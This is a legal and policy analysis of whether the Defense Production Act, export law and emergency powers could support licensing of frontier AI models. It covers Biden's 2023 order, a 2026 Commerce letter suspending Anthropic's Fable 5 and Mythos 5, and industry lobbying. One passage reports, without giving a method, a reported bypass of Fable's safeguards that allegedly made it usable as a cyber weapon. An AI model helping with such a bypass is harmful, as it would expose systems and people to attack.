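Both would work mainly as licenses to train. To stop a company from releasing a finished model, the government would also have to treat access to the model as a service it could allocate. If a developer reported alarming test results, the department might order it to offer the model only to approved laboratories until its safeguards improved. If the department issued the same order for every model above the compute threshold, and lifted it only when satisfied, it would be running a licensing system.

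Samuel Hammond, the economist who expected the government to block an unsafe model, made a simpler argument to Henshall in November 2023. Recent administrations had used the DPA to make companies produce things against their will, he said, and it could also make them stop. Trump's 2020 orders directing General Motors to make ventilators and meat-processing plants to stay open support the first claim, but Hammond gave no example of an order to stop.

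The best precedent for his view may be an April 2020 rule in which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the allocation power to prohibit exports of certain masks and gloves without its approval. FEMA could refuse approval, so this was a license requirement. But the rule was meant to keep scarce equipment available to American hospitals, whereas a license for AI models would keep a product away from American customers.

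### What the wording allows

Title I limits the government's control over how a material is distributed in the civilian market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), before using that control the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

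An AI model is hard to treat as a scarce good. Once a developer has trained it, another copy costs almost nothing, and the government would be intervening because too many people could get it. Rationing advanced chips would be easier to justify, since they were scarce in 2023. But the president would still have to show that the military could not otherwise get enough chips, which has little to do with whether a developer's safety tests were adequate.

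Government lawyers could answer that the limit applies only to materials, and that a chatbot on a company's servers is a service. A judge who reads the words literally might accept that. But this reading would mean that Congress carefully restricted the president's control over copper but let the president control almost any service in the economy.

### A power that presidents seldom use

James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has documented that the government has rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's remark that the broad language granting this power is the sort that executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

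LawAI wrote that no administration had used the power since the end of the Cold War. Rozenshtein counts pandemic measures that redirected medical supplies as uses of it, and FEMA's export rule suggests he is right. Still, those measures were meant to secure supplies. LawAI thought uncertainty about the power's legitimate scope might partly explain why presidents had avoided it, and called using it to license AI "unprecedentedly aggressive".

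Judges may doubt that Congress created a sweeping power in 1950 if nobody noticed it for more than seventy years, although a law remains in force even if presidents don't use it.

### The steel mills and the major questions doctrine

In April 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons for Korea. The DPA already included a procedure for taking property, but Truman did not follow it, and his lawyers said it was too cumbersome for the crisis. He relied instead on his powers as president and commander in chief, and lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

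*Youngstown* therefore did not decide what Title I allows, and a president who ordered a model blocked could distinguish the case by citing Title I. The case would be a serious obstacle if a judge ruled that Title I did not cover the order. The president would then have to rely on constitutional powers alone, as Truman did, to control a private company's product inside the United States. Congress also let the requisition power expire the year after the ruling, which would make it harder to argue that lawmakers wanted presidents to have such control.

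The major questions doctrine is a more direct threat. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. A license for the main products of one of the country's most valuable industries, based on a little-used clause from 1950, would invite that objection. Biden's lawyers had reason to take it seriously, because the Court had relied on the doctrine in June 2023 when it struck down his plan to cancel student debt.

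In February 2026 the Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, and Rozenshtein cites the ruling as another use of the doctrine. But only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. The other three reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. The ruling came too late to influence Biden, but it would make a license under Title I riskier for a later president. Mehra had treated it as an open question whether the doctrine applied to executive orders as well as agency rules, and Trump had imposed the tariffs by executive order.

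The government could reasonably reply that Congress wrote the DPA to let presidents direct parts of the economy, so some compulsion under it should be expected. Rozenshtein accepts this, but thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products. Mehra adds that courts defer more to presidents on foreign affairs and national security. That deference would help an order aimed at a specific foreign threat more than a general license for American companies with American customers.

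### Why a company would have sued

Charles Blanchard, a former Air Force general counsel, thought using the DPA to block a model would be a stretch. He told Henshall that even using it to require disclosure was "very aggressive" and open to challenge.

He doubted that anyone would sue over the reports, because nearly all the affected companies were already working with the government on safety. An order blocking a release would have hurt a developer far more than a reporting requirement did, and the developer could have asked a judge to suspend the order within days.

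Later legal reviews were closer to Blanchard's view than to Hammond's. When Trump's White House was considering a review system for new models in May 2026, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the DPA was an unlikely basis for making such a system compulsory. Even forcing a company to give the government its model for testing, they argued, did not clearly fit any part of the act. They preferred a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before release.

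### The complaint that reporting already went too far

Some critics thought Biden had exceeded the DPA merely by asking for reports. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, gave a House subcommittee three reasons in March 2024. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, argued that:

- the act exists to increase defense production, and the order would discourage production if it did anything
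- the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and Congress was already considering dozens of AI bills
- the act is for emergencies, and there was no emergency

The argument about emergencies is the weakest of these. The act mentions meeting defense requirements in peacetime, and Congress has been considering a bill to restrict Title I to declared emergencies, which would be unnecessary if the act already did so.

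The argument that the DPA is about production is stronger, because AI companies were already producing enough AI. But section 705 also allows studies of what American industry can do, and a government that wants to know whether it can rely on AI for defense has reason to ask how secure and reliable the models are. LawAI's author thought the main public arguments against the reporting duty, including the one about production, were "legally dubious". The author was more troubled by the use of section 705 for continuous reporting in peacetime. President George H. W. Bush warned in 1992 that even collecting industrial data in peacetime would intrude on American businesses.

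Mehra, then a law student at Yale, agreed with Chilson that Biden had gone too far. She wrote that the order rested on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias. That is true of parts of the order, but the reporting section was about dangerous capabilities. She also thought Trump could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if he tied the demand to foreign threats. She therefore objected partly to Biden's reasons for wanting the information, and a better-drafted order might have resolved that objection.

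Nobody had challenged the reporting duty in court when LawAI published its study, and Trump revoked the order six months later, so judges never decided whether the duty was legal. But if the reporting duty was legally questionable, a license under the same act would have been much more vulnerable. A lawsuit over a license might also have led a court to rule that the DPA did not cover AI safety at all, and the White House could have lost the reporting duty as well.

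### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted all the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", and gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until that Friday to agree.

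Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, and called this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII. He distinguished two demands the Pentagon might make.

The government might want the existing Claude model without the contractual restrictions. It could argue that this was the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were part of the service, and that it sold no unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

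If the Pentagon instead wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, that would look much more like a demand for a new product. Some agencies have claimed that the DPA can compel a company to make things it does not ordinarily supply, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The act's regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled First Amendment question, because a court might treat a developer's choices about what its model will output as protected expression.

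Rozenshtein's analysis has mixed implications for a license. If the allocation power lets the president remove conditions from the sale of a model, a future administration could claim that it also lets the president add conditions, such as a requirement to pass a safety test. But Hegseth wanted the military to have more access to an AI model, which is close to the DPA's original purpose, while a license would restrict access for everyone.

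The government never tested its theory in court. When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk instead of invoking the DPA. Rozenshtein had pointed out before the deadline that Hegseth needed only a credible threat, since a company facing criminal penalties may give in before a judge can rule. Biden's officials could have used the same legal uncertainty in private to discourage a dangerous release, but they could not have built a dependable licensing system on it.

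### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress later extended them to September 30, 2026. A stopgap law then extended them to December 11, 2026, according to the Congressional Record (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the House passed the law by 370 votes to 48 on September 1 and that Trump signed it the next day. The powers were therefore still in force on December 5, 2026, with six days left unless Congress extended them again.

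The government has kept using the Defense Production Act for more traditional purposes. In October 2026, Trump announced plans to spend up to $150 million under Title III of the Act on American oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

Short extensions make the act a poor foundation for a license. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts until Congress renewed the act. A licensing office based on Title I might also have had to stop making decisions, leaving developers unsure whether they could release their models.

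Congress may also narrow Title I. A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend most of the powers to 2031 but let presidents use Title I only for a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The March version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also limit controls on the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days. Those terms would make a permanent license for AI models almost impossible. The Senate had no matching bill as of August.

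### How much the act's limits explain

The DPA's limits are a good explanation for why Biden did not use it to create a general license. Section 705 gave officials no power to refuse a license, and Title I would have required them to stretch a rationing power into permanent control of a product that was not scarce. The government would probably have lost in court.

The explanation is weaker for an emergency involving a single dangerous model. Title I gave Biden at least an arguable basis for a temporary order, which might have delayed the model for weeks before a judge blocked it. Biden's 2023 executive order did not reserve that option or specify when officials might use it. Officials may have thought the legal risk was too great, or may not have wanted the power. The public record does not show whether they ever asked government lawyers about Title I.

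## Could export controls or emergency powers have supported a license?

Unlike the Defense Production Act, export law is already a licensing system. Congress wrote it so that officials could refuse permission. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which collected developers' reports under Biden's order, handles applications for export licenses. It is less clear whether a law about sending things abroad can control what an American company releases at home.

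### How an export license can reach a domestic release

The bureau lists more than 3,000 items, including goods, software and technical information, that companies need a license to export to some or all countries. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review license applications. A company that exports without a required license risks civil and criminal penalties. These powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

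If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A chip company in California may therefore need a license before it shows a restricted design to a Chinese engineer in its own office. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule doesn't apply to releases to citizens or lawful permanent residents.

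A company that offers a product to the American public also offers it to foreign students, workers and visitors, and it seldom knows which customers are foreign. If the company needs a license to give them access, it has to check every customer's nationality or withdraw the product.

The bureau can also act quickly. Adding an item to the list normally requires a public rule, but the bureau can instead send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a license for particular exports. LawAI cites an August 26, 2022 letter to Nvidia that immediately restricted sales of certain chips to China and Russia. Biden's Commerce Department sent that letter, so his officials were familiar with the tool when he signed his order.

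Another rule forbids Americans to "support" foreign weapons programs or certain foreign military intelligence services without a license. Support includes any service that a person knows may help them. LawAI notes an argument that giving people access to an AI model could sometimes qualify, which might let the bureau restrict even an open-weight model. But the developer would have to know about the forbidden use, and developers who release a model publicly usually don't know who will use it or for what purpose.

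### Published code and the Bernstein case

Export rules generally exempt software and information that anyone can get and pass on freely, so LawAI concluded that they usually can't stop people from publishing open-source software. An export license would therefore have been least effective against open-weight models.

The exemption also helps the government avoid a constitutional problem. In the 1990s the government required a license to export strong encryption software, and it counted posting the source code on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he wanted to publish an encryption program. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, backed him and still cites its encryption litigation for the principle that "code is speech".

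Bernstein won in the district court, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed with him by two votes to one. The majority treated the license as a prior restraint, a rule that lets officials forbid speech before anyone has heard it. Courts are especially suspicious of such rules, and the majority thought this one gave officials too much discretion and speakers too little protection.

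That September the appeals court agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case went back to the district court. A judge there dismissed it in 2003 after the government indicated that it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the licensing rule was valid. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, though it is still a warning to government lawyers.

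It is also an imperfect guide to AI. Programmers read source code to learn from one another, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way. LawAI thought this difference might make weights easier to restrict than source code. It also thought the government could usually control secret commercial software without raising a serious First Amendment objection. A license requirement for a closed model would have been easier to defend under the Constitution than one for publishing an open model.

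### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The threat that prompts the emergency must come wholly or largely from abroad. Presidents rely on this law for most economic sanctions. LawAI counted 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act since 1976, and IEEPA was the only or primary law invoked in 65 of them.

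LawAI sketched how a president might use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to create a partial license. The president could require foreign companies to meet safety standards before selling AI models in the United States, and American companies to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. Neither rule would stop an American company from selling a dangerous model to an American customer, because that sale has no foreign party. Congress also exempted "informational materials" from the act, and it is unclear whether that exemption covers model weights.

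Biden used the act much more narrowly, only for his order's reporting rules on foreign cloud customers. In a letter to Congress on the day he signed the order, reproduced in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he relied on an emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The Commerce Secretary could use every power in the act, but only to carry out the reporting rules.

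An emergency over hacking was already in force, and IEEPA lets officials prohibit transactions as well as monitor them, but the order's drafters asked only for information. That choice made legal sense for a policy about domestic developers, whom IEEPA mostly doesn't reach. The Supreme Court's February 2026 decision striking down a later president's emergency tariffs, which rested on the same act, also suggests that caution was wise.

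Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, an even older emergency power, looks less useful. It lets the president close or take over devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Some lawyers might stretch that to cover data centers. LawAI wrote that no president had ever used the section and thought it unlikely that one would use it for AI.

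### The weights rule of January 2025

A week before Biden left office, his Commerce Department applied export law directly to AI models. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited sales of advanced chips, required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as the reporting duty. Open-weight models were exempt.

The rule governed where developers could send a model's weights. A developer might have needed a license to copy them to a data center abroad, where a foreign government or thief could more easily obtain them. The developer could still have trained the model in the United States and offered it to the American public without a license.

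No developer ever had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department as saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes what followed as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

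The rule is good evidence that Biden's officials had come to believe they could license model weights. It is much weaker evidence that they believed this in October 2023, because they had fifteen months in between to develop the legal theory. Even when they issued the rule, they didn't use that theory to control domestic releases.

### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

Trump's administration returned to the subject in 2026, when models had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, but it canceled the signing about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning. Sacks reportedly relayed an industry concern that voluntary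 reviews would become a licensing system in practice.

The leaked draft already contained a sentence meant to calm that fear, and Trump kept it in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also stated that nothing in that section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

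The disclaimer applied only to its own section of the order, and a later section preserved every power that the law already gave to agencies. Trump had promised not to build a licensing system out of the voluntary framework, but the Commerce Department could still require export licenses, and it did so ten days later.

### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic announced Fable 5, a model for the general public with safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5, a model for selected partners with stronger cybersecurity abilities. On June 12 the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, said that Lutnick threatened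 criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company was complying but disagreed. The company believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

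The administration gave a very different account. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass could make Fable work as a cyber weapon (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's response had damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

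Outsiders can't settle the technical dispute, because the government hasn't published its evidence. But if Sacks's account is right, the legal order made a difference, because Anthropic had turned down a request and then obeyed the letter ordering it to act within hours.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, the same instrument Biden's officials had used on Nvidia. Lutnick cited a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

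This was a license in the full sense, because the government could refuse it. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 requirement for a list of approved organizations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter also recorded a promise from Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he removed the requirement for both models altogether four days later. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

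### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible" on June 15, when the letter was still secret and he had to infer its legal basis from Anthropic's description. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and lawyers could then see the extent of Lutnick's action.

Fable's users type requests and get answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department had long not treated that kind of service as an export. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies rely on and which were still on the bureau's website. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that in 2016 the bureau said that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

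One possible answer for the government was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A foreign rival that asks Fable enough questions can copy some of its abilities without seeing the weights, and Anthropic itself had often complained of this. But the export rules' definition of a deemed export covers source code, which programmers write, and leaves out object code, which computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. If that risk doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

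Rozenshtein suggested a better argument. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's answer might qualify if it contained working code for a cyberattack. This theory could support a license for particular outputs, but Lutnick restricted the whole model, including answers about cooking. His letter also didn't identify the controlled items that the model would help people make.

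The military intelligence rule was also a poor match for a worldwide ban, because it concerns particular countries and Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, including a Canadian programmer working on software for lawyers. Mayer Brown did think the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also had doubts. They wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the steps the 2018 act requires before officials control an emerging technology, including public notice and consultation with other agencies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one for this kind of letter, S&P Global (2026)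 reported.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau explicit power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau did not already have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have.

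### A lawsuit that ended before a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court. It was already suing the government because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk, and it had good reason to prefer a quick settlement to a long case about its newest products. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

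One of Anthropic's customers did sue. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, filed a complaint in Washington on June 23. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion depended on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction suspending the order in the meantime.

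Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the 2018 export act and that no existing export category covered access to a model hosted in the cloud. It also argued that the models were "informational materials," which IEEPA exempts. That last argument had an obvious problem, because Lutnick had relied on the export act, which has no such exemption.

The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The restriction had lasted eighteen days. If a government lifts an order this quickly, it may never have to defend it, so a short ban is useful to officials even if a judge would eventually have found it unlawful.

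### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The government restricted OpenAI's next model without any known legal order. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first such request to an American company before a launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" abilities.

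OpenAI agreed, though Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. It gave the model to the partners on June 26 and held daily technical talks with the government about a wider release, which it announced in early July. Altman called the process "very productive". Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision.

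That denial may be legally accurate. Nobody has identified a statute that required OpenAI to wait, so under this report's definitions the company had no license to obtain. But it made its choice while Anthropic's models were still under export controls. Kessler, the official who sends the letters, later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. Hearing this from him gives a company a strong incentive to volunteer.

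Officials also gained influence over who could use the models early. CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in their cybersecurity programs (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

The public knows little about how the government judges a model. The order is public, but the tests for measuring hacking ability are classified. In early August officials showed a draft of the voluntary framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. The framework was still secret in October, and Conner's list of open questions included who had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.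 Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework in use matches the order's promise not to require permission.

### What was open to Biden's officials in 2023

Biden's Commerce Department could have sent a letter like Lutnick's. The export act dated from 2018 and the military intelligence rule from 2021, and the department had used the same kind of letter on Nvidia in 2022. Under the department's reporting rule, developers would have reported bad test results to the bureau that sends such letters. The bureau could then have imposed a license requirement within days, and the developer might well have withdrawn the model, as Anthropic did.

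Whether the law would have supported the bureau depends on what the developer was doing.

| What the developer wants to do | Could export law require a license? |
|---|---|
| Send a closed model's weights abroad | Yes, probably; the January 2025 rule did so, though no court reviewed it |
| Let a foreign employee in the United States handle the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Let foreign nationals use the model over the internet | Doubtful; Lutnick required it in 2026 without a court ruling |
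| Offer the model only to verified citizens and permanent residents | No, because nobody foreign receives anything |
| Publish the weights for anyone to download | Generally not, because of the exemption for published material |
| Train a model in the United States with no foreign staff | No |

The fourth row shows the main reason export law could not have supplied the license Altman or Blumenthal and Hawley wanted. Lutnick's letter cut off American customers only because Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality. With a few months' notice, a developer could have asked customers for proof of citizenship or residence and sold the model to Americans, including criminals, without a license.

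In 2026 the government made a company withdraw one model for a few weeks. The company complied, so no judge tested the government's legal theory, and the episode doesn't prove that Biden could lawfully have licensed AI models. The same untested theory was available in 2023, but using it would have been harder then. No developer had reported a model with hacking abilities like those of Mythos, and officials would have had less evidence of a threat from foreign spies.

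It is harder to establish what Biden's officials believed. No public statement from 2023 shows them considering an export license as a way to stop a domestic release. The department's own opinions held that using software in the cloud was not an export, so officials may sincerely have thought that the law gave them no way to do this. Buchanan's remark in December 2024 that the government lacked control over releases fits that belief, and he made it only a month before the administration issued its rule on weights. But officials may also never have considered the question, because they thought of export controls as a way to keep technology from China, not to protect Americans from a product made at home.

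## Did the companies' preferences decide the matter?

AI companies disagreed about how the government should regulate them. In 2023 two of the best-known companies asked for federal licensing, while others wanted existing regulators to oversee AI or hoped for as little regulation as possible. Anyone who claims that "the companies" got their way has to explain which companies, and how they changed what Biden ordered.

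### A divided industry

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. More than 1,400 comments arrived by the June deadline. The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* compared several of them and found that nearly every technology group accepted some regulation but disagreed about who should regulate.

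OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a new national agency that would license developers. Google opposed a "Department of AI" and wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to advise the agencies that already regulate each industry. The FDA would presumably have overseen medical AI, and bank regulators would have overseen lending software. The institute can't enforce anything, so Google's plan would have depended on how much power each agency had. Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, also thought that existing rules addressed part of the problem. IBM had made a similar argument to the Senate in May, when it asked for rules on risky uses and opposed a new agency.

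Google's opposition counts against the theory that big developers wanted licensing to keep out competitors. Google could have afforded to comply as easily as Microsoft, and it had as much to gain from a barrier against start-ups.

Anthropic's position was closer to a license than its wording suggests. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), submitted to the NTIA, proposed that developers register large training runs with the government before starting them. Each registration would be confidential and would include the model's size, the expected completion date, a safety plan and the procedures for halting the run. Outside experts would have to red-team an advanced model before its developer could release it. If a model exceeded a risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators.

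Anthropic's summary of its recommendations doesn't use the word "license" or specify who would decide when a halted model could go ahead. If the regulator would decide, the plan gave it the power to refuse. But Anthropic thought researchers still had to work out the risk threshold, and it wanted good outside testers to be available before the government made their tests compulsory. For the near term it mainly wanted registration and disclosure.

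Meta showed its position mostly through its products. On July 18, 2023, it released Llama 2, a model whose parameters most people and companies could download and use for free. In October, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that regulating AI research was counterproductive. The position of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all these companies, was less clear. Its chief scientist had supported making sure AI was safe before release but doubted that any one country could control it.

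Venture investors were the most hostile. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, argued in a June 2023 essay that big AI companies should be free to build as fast as they could, but that the government shouldn't protect them as a cartel. After Biden signed his order, people from the firm joined other investors and founders in a letter complaining that the order defined dual-use foundation models too broadly. They feared the definition would burden small companies and open-source developers.

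The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the largest business lobby, also preferred to build on existing law. It told the NTIA that regulation should depend on risk and fill gaps in current rules. Business Roundtable (2023), an association of more than 200 chief executives from every sector of the economy, and SIIA (2023), which represents more than 450 software and information companies, also submitted comments, so firms that would never train a frontier model had a stake in the rules too.

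| Company or group | Date and document in 2023 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May, Altman's Senate testimony | Licensing or registration above a threshold of capability |
| IBM | May, Christina Montgomery's Senate testimony | Rules for risky uses; no new agency |
| Microsoft | May, Microsoft's blueprint; September, Brad Smith's Senate testimony | Licenses for highly capable models and the data centers that run them |
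| Andreessen Horowitz | June, Marc Andreessen's essay | Freedom to build; no protected cartel |
| Anthropic | June, comment to the NTIA | Registration of large training runs; compulsory outside tests; a halt for models that are too dangerous |
| Google | June, comment to the NTIA, quoted by the Washington Examiner | Existing regulators, with technical advice from a central agency |
| Scale AI | June, comment to the NTIA | Existing rules |
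| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | June, comment to the NTIA | Risk-based rules that fill gaps in existing law |
| Meta | July, release of Llama 2 | Open release of model parameters |
| Nvidia | September, William Dally's Senate testimony | Safety before release; doubts that any country can control AI |

### Where the order resembled what companies had offered

The best evidence of company influence is the order's resemblance to the July commitments, which the White House had worked out with the companies. Altman wrote in his May testimony that he had discussed AI with Biden, Harris and senior officials that month, and that OpenAI looked forward to working with the administration "to announce meaningful steps". So in May, two months before the White House announced the commitments, at least one company already expected a joint announcement.

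Biden's order then required developers to report on red-team tests and the protection of model weights, both of which the commitments had covered. This placed little burden on the companies, and several welcomed the order. Smith called it a critical step forward, and Google was confident that its existing practices would fit it.

However, a company's public welcome for a rule is not a reliable guide to what it wants, because it can leave criticism to its trade group. Google, Meta and Amazon had all signed the July commitments, but NetChoice, a trade group whose members included all three, called the order an "AI red tape wishlist".

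The order also went beyond the companies' July commitments, which didn't include telling the government about planned training runs or the location of their computing clusters. The duty to report planned runs looks more like Anthropic's registry. Anthropic had suggested 10^26 operations as a plausible threshold for registration, and the order used the same figure four months later. Both the order and Anthropic treated computing power as a temporary substitute for better tests.

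The match doesn't prove that officials copied Anthropic. Anderljung and colleagues used 10^26 as an example in July 2023, and any official who wanted to exempt existing models but cover the next generation might have chosen a round number in that range. If officials did use Anthropic's paper, its proposals about information influenced the reporting duty, but officials left out the compulsory outside tests and the halt for dangerous models that Anthropic had also asked for.

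Microsoft's plan has a similar problem. Microsoft wanted data centers to check their customers' identities, and Biden's order told the Commerce Department to propose rules on foreign customers of cloud companies. But Trump had ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2021, more than two years before Microsoft published its plan.

### Who had access

The companies did have access to senior officials. According to the White House (2023), the officials at the May 4 meeting included the vice president, the commerce secretary, the chief of staff, the national security adviser and the White House counsel. They met with Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. By the end of May, OpenAI and Microsoft had both publicly called for a license.

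Altman also courted Congress. Fortune (2023) reported that he had dinner with dozens of lawmakers the night before his testimony. Several of them told CNBC that he had impressed them.

Smith visited the White House dozens of times during Biden's presidency, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet that presented the visits as part of a Microsoft influence campaign. It also reported that Microsoft executives had given generously to Biden's reelection campaign. Fortune (2024) found one visit by Elon Musk, who had just started his own AI company. He discussed AI with senior aides on September 13, 2023, but didn't meet Biden. Visitor logs can show that Smith had more opportunities than Musk to make his case, but they don't record what either man asked for or whether anyone agreed.

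Lobbying disclosures are even harder to interpret. The consumer group Public Citizen reviewed five years of them for its report *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*. It counted more than 3,400 lobbyists working on AI issues for companies and other organizations in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022. About 1,100 of them lobbied the White House, nearly twice as many as lobbied any single federal agency.

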